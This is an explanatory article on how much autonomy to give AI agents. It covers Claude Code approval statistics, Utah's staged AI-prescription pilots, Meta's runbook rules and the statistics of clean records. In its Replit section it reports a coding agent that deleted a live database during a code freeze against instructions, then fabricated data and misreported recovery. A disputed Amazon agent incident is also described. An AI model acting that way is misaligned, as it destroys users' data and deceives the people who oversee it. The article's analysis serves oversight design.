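Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions than new ones. According to jc-aiwiki, a summary of Anthropic's February 2026 study, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which no action waits for permission, in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with at least 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent. They also interrupted about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with around ten sessions.

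Compared with less experienced users, experienced users run another fifth of their sessions without any approvals and interrupt four more turns in every 100. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, in which people stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and emphasises how small the increase in interruptions is. Habit could also explain the pattern, if people stop checking because nothing has gone wrong yet.

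Users can interrupt more often without paying closer attention, because a permission prompt lets them refuse a bad action, while in an auto-approved session they have to interrupt to stop it. For this difference to explain the whole rise in interruptions, users would have to interrupt about 21 per cent of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1 per cent in the others, assuming both kinds of session have the same number of turns. That gap is so wide that something else, such as the length of the tasks, probably differs too.

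The experienced users may also have preferred auto-approval from the start. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so those with 750 sessions by mid-February were heavy users who had averaged about five a day. Anthropic accepts that part of the trend may come from people changing the default setting, manual approval, to suit themselves.

Following the same users over time would show whether individuals change. To distinguish monitoring from habit, researchers would also need to know which turns were going wrong. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 turns go wrong. An attentive user might interrupt 54 of those and 36 of the others, while an inattentive user interrupts 9 and 81. Both interrupt 9 per cent of all turns, but the attentive user catches six times as many mistakes. Researchers could also check whether experienced users return to manual approval for risky tasks.

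Anthropic's figures for its own staff are ambiguous in the same way. Staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which may mean that Claude needed less correction or that the staff watched it less.

### Utah's rule for AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. The AI prescribes only low-risk skin treatments for adults. Conditions called hard stops, such as severe acne, pregnancy and breastfeeding, block a prescription or send the patient to a physician.

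The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company twelve months' relief from specified state rules and makes its safety protocol binding. Any change to the protocol needs the signatures of all parties. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | What physicians do |
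|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | 4 weeks | Two independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | None given | One reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation and side effect |

To advance, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the AI must not have missed any hard stops. It also requires the company to report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours. Prescribing without prior approval then pauses immediately, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

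Meta applies a similar rule to RACER's runbooks, each of which stores instructions for one kind of code change. According to Adams and colleagues, a runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people before RADAR may merge its changes. It must also have a minimum number of merged changes. Each runbook is judged on its own record, so one with a history of reverts stays blocked even if another makes identical edits without trouble.

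Utah has also moved towards separate records. Doctronic, another company in the programme, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for nearly 200 medicines. Under its original agreement, it could advance after filling 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per medicine. It now has to fill 250 for each group of medicines.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

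(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 100 cases without a failure, the bound is 3 per cent. After 500 it is 0.6 per cent.

Utah's rules allow some disagreements, so a company that only just passes has proved less. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets stricter limits for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. It needs more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000. The table shows the highest rate of disagreement that remains plausible at each point, counting one prescription per patient:

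| Checkpoint | Cases | Bound with no disagreements | Bound with the most disagreements allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first stage | 100 | 3% | 10% (5 disagreements) |
| Legion, first stage | 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% (4 disagreements) |
| Nolla, after 500 patients | 500 | 0.6% | 7% (25 disagreements) |
| Legion, second stage | 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.6% (9 disagreements) |

A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, reports disagreements ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Nolla's rule allows no serious adverse events, but even if 500 patients had none, the true rate could still be six in 1,000.

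That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but it would be far too high for commands on a live database, where a 0.6 per cent chance of losing $50,000 costs $300 on average, while asking a person costs $5.

The review in Nolla's third stage is more likely to detect faults when the AI issues more prescriptions. With 1,000 a month, physicians would review 100. If a new fault affected 1 per cent of prescriptions, a random sample of 100 would miss it 37 per cent of the time. With 50 prescriptions a month, the sample would be five, and finding no errors in it would be very weak evidence that the AI was reliable.

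Volume matters as much for Meta's rule. A runbook that merges ten changes a day makes 600 in 60 days, so a record without incidents puts an upper bound of 0.5 per cent on its incident rate. At 2,000 changes a day, the total is 120,000 and the bound falls to 0.0025 per cent. But those changes may be near-copies of each other, and thousands of similar edits to simple code are weak evidence of how the runbook will handle an unusual file.

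### Why a clean record can mislead

Reviewers only record the errors they notice. If they catch a share *h* of errors, the bound on the error rate rises to about 3 ÷ (*h* × *n*). If physicians catch half, 100 cases with no recorded errors give a bound of 6 per cent. If reviewers catch 13.6 per cent, like Anthropic's testers, the bound is 22 per cent. If Nolla's two physicians each caught half independently, together they would catch three-quarters, and the bound would be 4 per cent. However, they may overlook the same errors, particularly if both see the AI's recommendation before deciding.

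A new model makes the old record less relevant. If a company replaces the model after 400 clean cases and the new one handles 100 more, only those 100 are direct evidence about the new model, so the bound returns to 3 per cent. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would need renewal for the same reason. A company can test the new model on the old cases before releasing it, but this won't cover requests that patients or programmers haven't made yet.

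An agent's failure rate can rise without any change to the model if its tasks become harder. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1 per cent of easy tasks and 5 per cent of hard ones. If 10 per cent of its tasks are hard, it fails 0.59 per cent of the time and has a 55 per cent chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. If such a run encourages the team to assign more hard tasks, until they make up half the total, the failure rate rises to 2.55 per cent.

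Luck matters more when an organisation tests many agents or runbooks. A runbook that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. Among ten such runbooks, the chance that at least one passes is 39 per cent. A rolling 60-day window increases the role of luck, because a runbook that fails can qualify later if its next 60 days happen to go well. Meta limits this by permanently blocking some runbooks that have caused incidents.

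Some harm takes longer to appear than the rule allows for. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. A physician who agrees that each renewal is reasonable might not notice this harm, and it would not show up in a count of serious adverse events over a few weeks.

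Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Continuous review might also miss harm that builds slowly, since each decision could look reasonable on its own. A scheduled assessment of the patient is more likely to catch it, and Utah limits how many renewals a patient may receive before seeing a clinician.

### When to return work to people

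One failure in 500 cases raises the upper bound on the estimated failure rate only from 0.6 to 0.95 per cent. The stronger reason to stop after a failure is that its cause may affect other cases, and the number affected is unknown until someone investigates.

If the harm is serious or permanent, it makes sense to pause first and investigate afterwards, since a false alarm causes only some delay and extra review. If faults are easy to undo, a team can wait for a pattern. When 1 per cent of a runbook's changes are normally reverted, a batch of 100 will have three or more reverts about 8 per cent of the time by chance alone, so a team that withdrew permission at three would often be reacting to chance.

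A team could start with rules like these:

| Event | Work that returns to people | When |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, or an action outside the agent's limits | Everything that uses the same access | Immediately, before anyone knows the cause |
| More reverts or disagreements than the agreed rate | That type of task | Once chance is an unlikely explanation |
| A new model, prompt or tool | Every task it affects | Before the new version goes live |
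| An unfamiliar kind of case | Those cases | From the first one |
| Nobody has reviewed the latest sample | Everything the sample covers | When the deadline passes |

If the invoice fix reaches customers and moves a sale from February to March, the team could require approval for changes to shared functions and still let the agent correct misspelt headings. If the agent instead changes dates in the live database without permission, the team should remove its database access, whatever task it was working on.

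Software can make some of these changes in autonomy by itself, as Claude Code does when it restores permission prompts after repeated blocks. But people need time to handle the work that returns to them. At five minutes each, the 25,000 code changes of RADAR's busiest day would take people more than 2,000 hours, so pausing the automation completely would leave most of them waiting. A team should decide beforehand which code changes can wait.

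### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. Lemkin had imposed a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the code. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. Both restrictions were only instructions, and the agent could still delete data from the live database even though it was working in development, where programmers build and test software.

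The agent then made recovery harder. It fabricated data that covered up the error, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), and told Lemkin that restoring the database wouldn't work. The OECD's record describes the loss as permanent, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun separating development and production databases automatically. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and developed a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes without risking live code. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* adds that Masad promised a code freeze the agent would have to obey.

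Separating the databases, as Replit did, is a better remedy for this failure than making users approve more actions, because it protects the data even if the agent ignores an instruction or the user approves a bad command. It also lets the agent keep working freely on test data. But someone eventually has to move changes into production, and that step still needs a check.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

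Amazon reportedly responded to outages by adding human approval. In March 2026, its shopping site went down for nearly six hours after a faulty software release. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times report, describes a briefing note requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note also mentioned a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread effects.

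Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. It also said that engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, so the new rule is unconfirmed.

The cause of an earlier outage is also disputed. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) cites a report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated part of its environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. Amazon blamed people instead of AI. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that the company called the December outages "extremely limited" and has tended to treat such incidents as access problems.

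If the problem was that an agent had too much access, narrowing its permissions would address it more directly than adding another approval. A senior engineer doesn't need to stop an agent from deleting a live environment if the agent lacks permission to do so. Approval is more useful for changes that an agent must be able to make but that could affect many customers.

Selecting changes for review because they are "AI-assisted" would also work poorly. Where engineers use AI for most of their code, senior engineers would have to review many harmless changes and would have less time for dangerous ones. The rule could also miss other failures. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's explanation that the one AI-related incident came from an engineer acting on inaccurate information. A senior engineer who reviewed only AI-assisted code might never have seen that decision.
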